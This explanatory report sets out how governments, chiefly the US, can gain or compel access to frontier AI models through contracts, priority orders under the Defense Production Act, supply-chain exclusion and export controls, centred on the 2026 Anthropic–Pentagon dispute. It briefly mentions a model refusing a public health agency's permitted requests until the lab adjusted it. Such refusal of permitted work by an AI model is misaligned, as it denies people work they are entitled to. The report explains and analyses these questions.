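# How governments can compel access to frontier AI for national security: procurement, priority orders, export controls and secrecy law

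## What does access to a frontier model mean, and why might a government have to force it?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few private companies, known in the field as labs, train these models. They include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the lab, so labs that charge for their best models usually guard the weights and sell use of the model.

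Governments want these models for defence and intelligence, and some already use them. US defence and intelligence agencies have worked with Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, called the Department of War in official documents since September 2025) gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's rules for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection.

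A government might consider forcing access when it and a lab cannot agree on a sale. The lab may have too little computing capacity to serve everyone at once, or it may keep its strongest model to itself. It may also refuse to sell for certain purposes. In early 2026, the Pentagon sought Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic kept mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons off limits, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). A government with several suppliers can buy elsewhere, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. Compulsion is worth the trouble only if the model a government is denied is clearly better than its substitutes, or if every lab refuses the same request.

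### Forms of access

"Access" covers at least seven different things, and a lab can grant one of them while refusing the rest.

The simplest form of access is ordinary use over the internet. An official types a request, or a program sends one through the lab's application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. Servers owned by the lab or a cloud company return an answer. The weights stay on those servers, and the lab can change the model, watch for misuse or close the account, as it can with any customer.

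A government may want the same service sooner, because computing capacity is limited and some customers have to wait at busy times. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes priority as a jump to the front of the API queue for the same product that everyone else gets. The US government has long used the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the President direct private industry for national defence, to get priority for other goods.

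Secret work requires a copy of the model on classified networks, which are closed to the public internet. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies since March 2025. A Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. The arrangement shifts control to the Pentagon, because Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model and, as Lin found, has no back door into it after installation. But Anthropic still trains the next version, so an agency that wants to keep up with the frontier continues to need the lab.

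Another demand is to use the model without the lab's usage limits, which are the contract terms or policies that list what customers may not do with it. The Pentagon's alternative is a clause permitting "any lawful use", and on 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed his department to put one into every contract for AI services. The clause changes nothing in the software, including the model's weights.

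Retraining changes the model's weights: the lab, or someone with its tools, trains the model further until it behaves differently. The obvious motive is to remove refusals, but a department could also want retraining rights for upkeep, even if it had no dispute with the lab over values. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the Pentagon needs AI systems open to modification and upgrade, partly so that new training data do not make them worse.

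Possessing a model's weights is the fullest form of access. A government that has them can run, copy and retrain the model even if the lab objects, but it needs the machines and engineers to do so. Its copy also becomes outdated as the lab trains newer models.

Last, a government may want to test a model before its release to learn what it can do, such as whether it can break into computer networks. Officials do not get to use the model in operations. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for this kind of testing. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to prepare for classified benchmarking and a government access period of up to 30 days. Google and Microsoft had already agreed in May to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according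 to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

### Where a limit can sit

A lab can restrict its model through the contract, through training or through software placed around the model. A government would need to take a different action to remove each kind of limit.

Usage limits are set by contract. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Lin called this "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. If Anthropic had found out that an officer was ignoring the limit, it could have complained, sued or ended the agreement.

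Limits trained into a model are part of its weights, so every copy has them, including a copy on a classified network. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to government action, gave examples in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and it trains the model to follow a written "constitution" of general principles, such as weighing helpfulness against avoiding harm. These limits are less exact than a contract term. Models sometimes respond in ways their trainers did not intend, so a lab cannot list everything its model will refuse.

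Filters are separate software that inspects requests or answers and can block them or send them elsewhere. The Indian Express reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, a filter passes some questions on cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. For Mythos 5, which went to a small group of cyber experts and infrastructure providers, Anthropic lifted the safeguards in some areas, which required no retraining. On Claude Gov, the filter only records a risk score for each request. It cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

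Removing one kind of limit leaves the other two in place. An agency may win an "any lawful use" clause and still have lawful requests refused, because the refusals are trained into the model's weights. Another agency may run a copy with no filter and still be bound by its contract. Something close to the first case occurred in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude and the model refused some of its requests. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Changing the contract's wording would not have done that by itself. A lab can drop a usage limit by not objecting, but removing a trained-in limit requires work from its engineers, and it is harder to find a law that compels them to do it.

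### What a state can do

State powers over a lab sort fairly well by what the government does with them.

| Power | Main American instrument | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | Procurement contracts | Whatever the lab agrees to sell |
| Order | Rated orders, which a supplier must normally accept and fill before its other orders; the DPA's allocation power over how materials, services and facilities are distributed, and on what conditions | Service ahead of other customers, and possibly service on changed terms, which lawyers dispute |
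| Exclude | A supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets an agency shut a supplier out of its systems and its contractors' work | No access, but pressure on the lab |
| Forbid others | Export controls | Fewer foreign users of the model |
| Keep secret | Classification and secrecy orders | Control over who learns of a model or a discovery |
| Seize | Taking the property itself | The weights |

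Only buying, ordering and seizing give the government a model directly. When an agency excludes a lab, it gives up the lab's product, so exclusion leads to access only if the lab fears the loss enough to change its terms, or if other labs change theirs to avoid the same treatment.

Export controls and secrecy orders also work indirectly, by denying the model, or knowledge of it, to others. The export order that Anthropic received in June 2026 barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Such an order can keep a capability from rivals while the home government is still allowed to buy it, and can give officials something to trade when negotiating with a company that wants its foreign market back. It does not require the lab to fulfill any request from the Pentagon.

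American law has separated ordering a company to act from seizing its property for over seventy years. The original DPA included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953 and kept the power to direct companies, according to a history of the act by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A company under a DPA order still owns its product and runs its business.

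### Who may give the order

A government needs little special authority to buy access to a model. The lab may decline to sell, and the government may choose another vendor. Judge Lin, who ruled against the Pentagon on nearly everything, still wrote that it was free to pick its AI vendor. But no American President or department has a general power to tell private companies what to make or whom to serve, so an official who issues such an order needs authority from a law or, more rarely, from the Constitution.

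The law in question is usually a statute, meaning an act of Congress, such as the DPA. Most of the DPA's powers carry an expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* explains, and Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times. It lapsed from October to November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, though they can arguably still place orders under ones already awarded, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The current expiry date is 11 December 2026, set by a short extension in the funding act that President Trump signed on 2 September.

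Agencies write regulations to fill in a statute's details. A regulation binds companies as law does, so long as it stays within the authority Congress granted. Under the Commerce Department's DPA regulation, for example, a company may reject a rated order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. The department can change that rule without new legislation.

An executive order is an instruction from the President to the government, and it reaches private companies only as far as some existing authority does. The White House text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the June order on model testing, opens with the usual words, "By the authority vested in me as President by the Constitution and the laws". President Biden's October 2023 order on AI could require labs to report on their training and safety tests because it invoked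 the information-gathering title of the Defense Production Act (DPA). Orders are also easy to undo. Trump revoked Biden's in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*.

A company that thinks officials have exceeded their powers can sue. Judges ask whether the statute grants the power, whether the officials followed its procedure, whether their reasons are sound and whether the Constitution forbids the result. Under the supply-chain statute that the D.C. Circuit applied in Anthropic's case, the head of an agency must find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The supplier then has 60 days to petition the court. Judges tend to defer to the executive on national security, within limits. When the FBI tried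 in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, a magistrate judge in New York refused one of the requests because, as Rozenshtein quotes the ruling, the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer."

A government's threat to compel access can work long before a judge reviews it. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court, for the point that a power that only might exist can give the government enough leverage to persuade a company to cooperate.

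Most of the evidence on these questions is American, partly because the best-known labs are American companies. US law reaches their staff, offices and weights directly, while most other governments deal with them as customers or as regulators of a local market. When Trump wanted an accord on AI regulation in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia all signed it, as Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The United States has also used or threatened several of these powers in public, and the resulting lawsuits put emails, contract drafts and official memoranda on the record.

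The main events of 2026 began on 9 January with the Pentagon's "any lawful use" memorandum. Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum on 24 February, Trump issued a directive against the company on 27 February, and the Pentagon issued its formal supply-chain notice on 4 March. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The first California ruling came on 26 March, and the D.C. Circuit refused a stay on 8 April. Executive Order 14409 followed on 2 June and the export order in mid-June. The California court gave judgment for Anthropic on 27 August. The DPA was extended on 2 September, and the voluntary accord came the same month. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, and Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October. The court dates come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

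## How much can the government get through contract terms alone?

In 2026 the Pentagon obtained much of what it wanted by contract alone, because OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted most of its terms after Anthropic refused. Some of the wording in their deals binds the government, but some only records a shared expectation.

### How the Pentagon buys a model

The US military buys AI by several routes, and the route affects which rights it gets. The simplest is a commercial-item contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rules for most federal purchasing. When the seller also offers the software to the public, the Pentagon normally accepts the seller's usual licence, minus any terms that conflict with federal law. A lab's usage limits therefore apply to the military unless the two sides agree to remove them.

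Congress also lets the Pentagon make "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside most of that rulebook. The Pentagon uses them mainly for research and prototypes, and nearly every term is negotiable, including who owns the results and how disputes are handled. The July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were prototype deals of this kind, announced by the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2025). Each had a ceiling of $200 million, which limits what the department may spend but doesn't commit it to spending that much.

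Little of the paperwork was public until The Intercept (2026) obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. According to The Intercept, the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a special version of its model with "minimal refusal rates". That was an attempt to use a contract to loosen limits trained into the model. OpenAI said publicly in February 2026 that it was not supplying "guardrails off" models, so the request is only weak evidence that the Pentagon got such a model.

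The military gets much of its AI through another company. A cloud provider hosts the model, or a prime contractor (the firm that holds the main contract) builds it into a larger system. Claude, for example, reached classified networks on partners' platforms. The lab contracts with the partner and the partner contracts with the Pentagon, so the lab's usage limits bind the Pentagon only if the partner includes them in its own contract. Prime contractors also pass government terms down to their suppliers, and Mondaq's *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data* advises AI companies to check for these terms before they negotiate.

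None of these routes normally transfers ownership of the weights. On a classified network, the government or its partner holds a copy, with a licence to run it. Any further rights to use the copy depend on "data rights", the defence term for the government's rights in software, documents and other material that a contractor delivers. Under "government purpose rights", for example, the government may modify the material and give it to other contractors for government work, but may not commercialise it. These rights apply to what the seller has to deliver, so selling only answers over a network, without delivering the weights, protects a lab better than most contract clauses would.

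### The January memorandum

In the Department of War's (2026) strategy memorandum of 9 January, Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, which ran out on 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The order binds the Pentagon's own buyers, and a lab faces it as a condition of sale. An existing agreement changes only if the lab signs an amendment, which is why the Pentagon had to go back to Anthropic.

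Hegseth also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". That helps an agency stuck with last year's model, but it doesn't provide access to models that a lab never releases. It also leaves less time for testing. Hegseth openly accepted that trade-off, writing that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment" (models not behaving quite as their makers intend).

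The same passage of the memorandum rejects models with ideological "tuning", so the Pentagon's contract language begins to affect how models are trained. On 20 October, John Tenaglia, the department's head of contracting policy, sent buyers templates for enforcing President Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Vendors must supply enough information for the department to judge whether a model is truthful and neutral. Trump's order forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments into a model's answers. It does not require a model to answer every lawful request, so the government would need some further argument to treat a refusal to help with, say, a weapon design as a breach.

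### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement within hours of the administration's move against Anthropic on 27 February. Because Hegseth had refused to concede Anthropic's two limits, observers suspected that OpenAI's safeguards were weaker or even ineffective, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*. OpenAI published part of the agreement the next day, and the suspicion was about half right.

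The opening clause in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The clauses after it appear to narrow that permission.

OpenAI's contract bars the department from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore forbids nothing where no existing rule requires human control. Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons even where the law allowed them. Repeating existing rules in the contract still has some value, because it lets OpenAI claim breach of contract where it would otherwise have no standing to enforce the Pentagon's internal policy. A similar clause covers other high-stakes decisions that already need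 a human's approval.

The February text on surveillance worked the same way. It listed the Fourth Amendment and several surveillance laws, and barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". After heavy criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences on 2 March. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The second extends this ban to deliberate tracking with purchased personal data.

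The difference between the two versions with the most legal effect is the one on bought data, since buying such data is mostly legal. The new wording is wider than Anthropic's limit in one respect, because it covers domestic surveillance generally, not only mass surveillance. But the word "intentionally" leaves out Americans' messages that an agency picks up while watching foreigners. The first sentence also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that the clause only restates the law. That reading seems weaker, because it would make the sentence on bought data redundant.

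Other assurances in OpenAI's statement have less certain force:

- The department "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. This promise is not in the contract sentences that OpenAI published.
- OpenAI says its contract fixes surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so a later change in the law would not loosen it. The published text dates only the Pentagon's weapons directive. "Department policy" in the human-control clause has no date, and a court could read it as policy at the time of use.
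- OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke it. The standard federal commercial clause obliges a seller to keep performing while a dispute is pending. An other transaction has that duty only if the parties write it in, so OpenAI's real position depends on terms it has not released.

OpenAI relies at least as much on how it delivers the model. It runs the service from the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its filters and has its own security-cleared engineers involved. Anthropic had no such view into Claude's use on classified networks. OpenAI argues that a cloud-only service cannot power fully autonomous weapons, which would need the model on the device. That argument is persuasive for a drone flying without a connection, but less persuasive for a system that picks targets on a remote server and sends them to a weapon.

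Google signed in April, on looser terms. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that, under the contract, the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. Lawyers normally write "shall not" to create a duty, so "should not" reads as an expectation. The next provision confirms this, because it gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI kept that decision for itself, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

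Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. If he is right, Google gave up more than a usage limit, although the reported wording covers settings and filters and does not mention retraining. Bullock also warned that OpenAI had published less of its contract than was known of Google's, and that unseen terms could undercut OpenAI's assurances.

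Much less is known about xAI's terms. It accepted "all lawful use" on classified systems, and Nolan mentions none of the surveillance or weapons wording found in the other two deals. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar language. By May the Pentagon had classified agreements with eight companies, according to AI Today's *DOD expands classified AI work with eight companies, excluding Anthropic*, though several mainly supply chips or cloud services.

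### What "lawful" leaves open

A clause that permits every lawful use restricts the government only as much as the law does, and different people can change different parts of that law.

| Rule | What it restricts | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Unreasonable searches and seizures | Courts, by interpretation; otherwise a constitutional amendment |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 | Electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence | Congress |
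| USA Freedom Act of 2015 | Bulk collection of Americans' phone records | Congress |
| Posse Comitatus Act | Use of the military to enforce domestic law | Congress |
| Executive Order 12333 | How intelligence agencies collect and keep information | The President |
| Directive 3000.09 | Design, testing and approval of autonomous weapons | The Pentagon |

The gap in surveillance law concerns data the government can get without compelling anyone to hand it over. Data brokers sell records of people's movements, purchases and browsing, and the legal experts Nolan consulted say the government may buy these and feed them to an AI system. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a long record of a phone's location, but the government had compelled a phone company to produce that record. Whether the same protection covers a purchase is unsettled. The need for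 analysts to piece the records together used to limit how much the government could do with such data. A capable model can do this for millions of people, and no statute was written with that in mind.

Weapons face even fewer legal limits. No act of Congress bans fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review some systems, but the Deputy Secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The law of war limits whom a force may attack and how, but it does not require a human operator. The Pentagon could rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a statute that guarantees the operator at least a few seconds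 to think, because otherwise human approval would become a formality. In April, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing such limits.

### The civilian clause and Congress

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for the federal government, circulated a draft for civilian agencies that contains a fuller version of the "any lawful use" idea. Reuters' *US draws up strict AI guidelines amid Anthropic clash, FT reports* (2026) reported that the draft mirrored measures the Pentagon was considering for its own contracts.

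GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". The system could not have refused a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but the vendor would not have had to retrain the model or alter its weights. So a lab would have had to give up its usage policy and any filter that enforced it, but could have kept refusals trained into the model.

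The draft also overrode any conflicting commercial terms and made the direct contractor responsible for the lab supplying the model, which would have closed the gap between a reseller's contract and a lab's policy. The lab would keep its base model, but the government would own any version customised for it, and the lab could not use that version for anyone else. The two sides could still agree to revise the licence terms for a particular order.

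Industry objected, and in June GSA published a rewritten clause. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new licence covers only the purposes and scope of work in the particular contract, and contractors need not disclose source code, weights or trade secrets. Washington Technology's *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (2026) reported that contractors at a July hearing welcomed many of the changes but still wanted clearer definitions. Comments closed on 3 August, and a law-firm guide that autumn still described the clause as a proposal. GSA backed down after many sellers objected together, whereas Anthropic held out alone against the Pentagon while its competitors signed.

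Congress has passed laws on how agencies buy AI but has not settled whether a vendor may limit how the government uses it. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets military policy, bars the Pentagon from buying AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among others. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) also describes a team to set standards for assessing models, including whether they comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. Intelligence agencies must adopt contract terms that let one agency reuse another's AI systems, and testing standards that include lawfulness.

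The defense authorization bills for fiscal year 2027 might shift the balance on ownership. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, July 2026) compared the House and Senate versions. Both made government purpose rights the default. The House version applied them to all software under a contract unless the contractor proved otherwise, while the Senate version applied them only to noncommercial products, which would exclude most of what labs sell. Under the House version, if a lab delivered model weights to a classified network, the Pentagon could argue that the weights are software and that it may therefore modify them and pass them to another contractor. The bills would also keep government data out of the training of commercial models.

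### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case begins with democratic authority. Voters choose the President, the President and Congress direct the military, and nobody elected the board of an AI company. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, drew a similar lesson from the Anthropic dispute, that one private company cannot control the rules of the US military. He also makes a practical argument. The talks with Anthropic had covered missile defence and drone swarms, and Michael wanted a partner who would not "wig out in the middle", according to Mint's *US drafts strict guidelines for AI companies after Pentagon's clash with Anthropic*. An officer who depends on a model during an operation cannot stop to ask a vendor's lawyers whether a use is allowed.

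A seller is normally free to decide what it sells and for what purpose, and a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. Google used this freedom in 2018 when, after protests by its staff, it declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. A lab also knows better than its customer where its model is unreliable, which is a non-political reason to limit the model's use in weapons.

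The democratic argument for letting the law set the limits is strong where Congress has decided the issue. It is weaker for autonomous weapons, because there "lawful" mostly means what the Pentagon's own directive permits, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Leaving the question to the law then leaves it to the department that wants the product, though that does not make a lab the right body to decide. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls the present system "regulation by contract" and considers it flexible but badly inadequate. A writer in Lawfare argues that contract limits are inadequate in practice because, if Anthropic refuses, the government gets an unconstrained model from someone else, and only a statute would survive a change of supplier or President.

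That argument also implies a limit to what the government can get through contracts. The Pentagon got its clause because it could turn to rival suppliers, and each lab that signed made it harder for the next to refuse. A supplier with no close competitor, or all the labs together, could keep refusing. Even after the deals, Toh and Mullins wrote in October that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. In February, while Anthropic was still refusing, Hegseth had already threatened to go beyond bargaining by invoking the DPA or shutting the company out of the defence supply chain.

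## Can the government order a lab to serve defence customers first?

The government probably can, if the lab already sells the service it wants. Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the President move defence orders ahead of a company's other work, and the Pentagon uses it every day for ordinary military goods. No administration has publicly used it on a frontier model, so any answer about labs has to rest on the wording of the statute and its regulations. In September 2026 Trump said that existing law, including the DPA, already gives the government power to rein in AI threats. Experts have warned that nobody has tested such laws against frontier models (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*).

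### What Title I authorises

The main provision is section 101 of the Defense Production Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*. The President may require a company to perform contracts that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before any others. To secure that priority, he may make a company accept an order if he finds the company able to fill it. He may also allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires.

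The power to make a company accept contracts matters to a lab that has fallen out with the Pentagon, because a power to reorder existing contracts would be useless against a lab that had signed none. The statute exempts employment contracts, so the government can order a lab to deliver a service but can't order a particular engineer to keep working there.

The President must make two further findings before using these powers to control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market": that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting civilian supply badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". Congress gave the limit roughly this form in 1953, when it ended most Korean War controls on civilian goods. An ordinary rated order requires neither finding, because an order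 for one government customer does not control general distribution.

A plan to ration a lab's whole output might need both findings. Congress added services to the allocation power in 1991, but the civilian-market limit still mentions only "material", so a government lawyer could argue that the limit does not apply if access to a model is purely a service. A lab could reply that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) defines materials to include services ancillary to the use of a product. An administration could avoid the argument by making the findings, since they rest on the President's own judgement.

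### Does Title I cover access to a model?

The definition of "services" in 50 U.S.C. § 4552 is easy for the government to meet. It covers any effort "needed for or incidental to" the development, delivery or use of an industrial resource, or to other national defence programmes. Answering API requests and maintaining a copy of a model on a classified network both fit that wording.

A lab has more room to argue over the meaning of "national defense". The U.S. Code definition covers programmes for "military and energy production or construction", homeland security, space, stockpiling, help to foreign militaries, emergency preparedness and "any directly related activity". A lab could argue that analysing intercepted messages is neither production nor construction. I doubt this would succeed, because administrations have read the term loosely for decades. According to the Congressional Research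 Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), they have used the Act for purposes ranging from missile production to deliveries of baby formula.

The regulation also allows a priority rating only on orders that support an "approved program", meaning one that the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security has found in writing to be necessary or appropriate for the national defence. Each programme has a code, such as A1 for defence aircraft or A7 for defence electronic and communications equipment. A model built into a radar would fit A7, but a general-purpose assistant for Pentagon staff fits less obviously. Hegseth might have to approve a new programme first, which he could do by written determination without a vote in Congress.

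### How a rated order works

The President has delegated Title I powers to several departments by type of resource, such as food to the Department of Agriculture and energy to the Department of Energy. The Commerce Department covers all other resources, which would include AI services, and its Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Commerce lets the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, as well as the General Services Administration, rate their own orders. A Pentagon contracting officer can therefore rate a purchase without asking the White House or a court.

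Part 700 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the procedure, which uses two ratings, DO and DX. A DO order goes ahead of all unrated orders, and a DX order goes ahead of DO orders too. The Pentagon keeps DX for a small number of its most urgent programmes. Commerce can also issue a directive that outranks either rating.

A valid rated order must include the rating and programme code, a delivery date, an authorised signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the regulation. "As soon as possible" does not count as a date. If a contract lets an agency order service as needed, each request is a separate rated order and must have its own date. Agencies may not use ratings to get more than they need, or to get it sooner than they need it. A demand for all of a lab's capacity from now on would break both limits unless the agency could show that it needed all of it.

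The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing and 10 for a DX order. Some emergency orders allow as little as six hours. What the supplier may answer depends on the situation:

| Situation | What the supplier does |
|---|---|
| The order would delay unrated customers | Accepts |
| The supplier cannot meet the date at all | Rejects the date and offers the earliest possible one |
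| A DO order would delay DO or DX work already accepted | Rejects the date and offers the earliest possible one |
| A DX order would delay DX work already accepted | Rejects the date and offers the earliest possible one |
| The buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment | May reject |
| The supplier does not supply the item or perform the service | May reject |
| The supplier makes the item only for itself and has filled no orders for it in two years | May reject |

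A supplier can use the optional grounds for rejecting an order only if it treats its customers alike, and Commerce can still direct it to accept. When the government wants a changed product, the main points of dispute are whether a lab's usage limits are "regular terms of sale" and whether a model without those limits is a service the lab does not perform.

The exception for items made only for the supplier's own use matters for labs that hold back their strongest models. A lab that has never sold a model, or anything that counts as the same item, could refuse a rated order for it. Once the lab has sold some access, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share of production it sold in the past two years, whichever is greater. The drafters had factories in mind, and nobody has settled whether a new model is a new item or an improved version of one already on sale. The answer could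 determine whether the Pentagon can use a rated order to get an unreleased model, at least until Commerce issues a direction.

A supplier may not charge more for a rated order, or impose worse terms, than it would for a comparable unrated order. The Bureau of Industry and Security states that the supplier need not offer a lower price or better terms either.

A company that receives a rated order must use the same rating when it buys the goods and services it needs to fill that order, and its suppliers must do the same. A lab could therefore receive a rated order from a defence contractor without dealing with the Pentagon. It could also have to pass the rating on to the cloud company that rents it computing power, which would have to put the lab ahead of its unrated customers, some of which may be other labs. But without specific authority, a company can't use a rating to expand its plant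 or buy production equipment, so it probably couldn't use the rating on one Pentagon contract to order a new data centre full of chips.

Someone who wilfully breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A large lab could easily pay the fine, so the possibility of prison for its executives is the more serious threat. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and a lab that still refuses would be in contempt of court.

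The customers who lose out may have contracts promising them service. The U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations* shields a company from damages or penalties for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection against claims* repeats the rule for rated orders. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court set aside a jury's award to an airline for aircraft that the manufacturer delivered late while filling military orders during the Vietnam War. The protection covers only the results of compliance, so a lab that used a small rated order as an excuse to drop an unwanted customer would have a much weaker defence.

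### An invented example

Suppose a lab can supply 100 units of computing capacity and has sold 90 of them to ordinary customers under unrated orders. The Pentagon then sends a DO order for 25 units, followed by a DX order for 10. All the customers want continuous service over the same months, so the lab can't fill every order by rescheduling.

| Stage | Spare | Ordinary customers | DO order | DX order |
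|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the orders | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| After the DO order | 0 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| After the DX order | 0 | 65 | 25 | 10 |

The lab must accept the DO order, which uses up the 10 spare units and takes the other 15 from ordinary customers. No spare units remain when the DX order arrives, so ordinary customers lose another 10, for a total of 25 of their 90 units, or about 28%. The regulation does not rank ordinary customers against each other, so the lab chooses who loses service.

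The DO customer keeps all its capacity, although DX outranks DO, because the lab can fill both orders by cutting unrated work. The DO customer could lose some if only part of the lab's capacity suited the job. Suppose both orders need servers approved for classified work, and the lab has only 25 units of that capacity, all in use for the DO order. The lab must then move 10 units to the DX order, leaving the DO customer with 15. It must immediately tell the DO customer about the delay, giving reasons and a new date.

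Suppose that, in the original case, another DO order arrives for 70 units. Only 65 units are still allocated to ordinary customers, so filling the order would displace rated work the lab has already accepted. The lab must refuse the requested date and offer the earliest one it can meet.

The example leaves out the computing power that labs use to train new models. Companies must schedule their operations to meet the delivery dates of rated orders, and a training run is not an order, so it seems to have no protection. A lab short of capacity might prefer to delay its next model rather than cut off paying customers.

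### How the government has used the power

Title I began as a way to ration industrial supplies during the Korean War. From July 1951 the government used the Controlled Materials Plan to divide the supply of steel, copper and aluminium among military and civilian programmes each quarter. It has not used Title I on that scale since 1953.

Rated orders have become routine. The Pentagon has estimated that it places about 300,000 a year, a figure that became widely known in 2020. A guide for industry distributed by NDIA, a defence trade association, lists mine-resistant vehicles and surveillance platforms among its examples. Most suppliers treat a rating as an ordinary term of a purchase order, and few disputes about ratings reach court.

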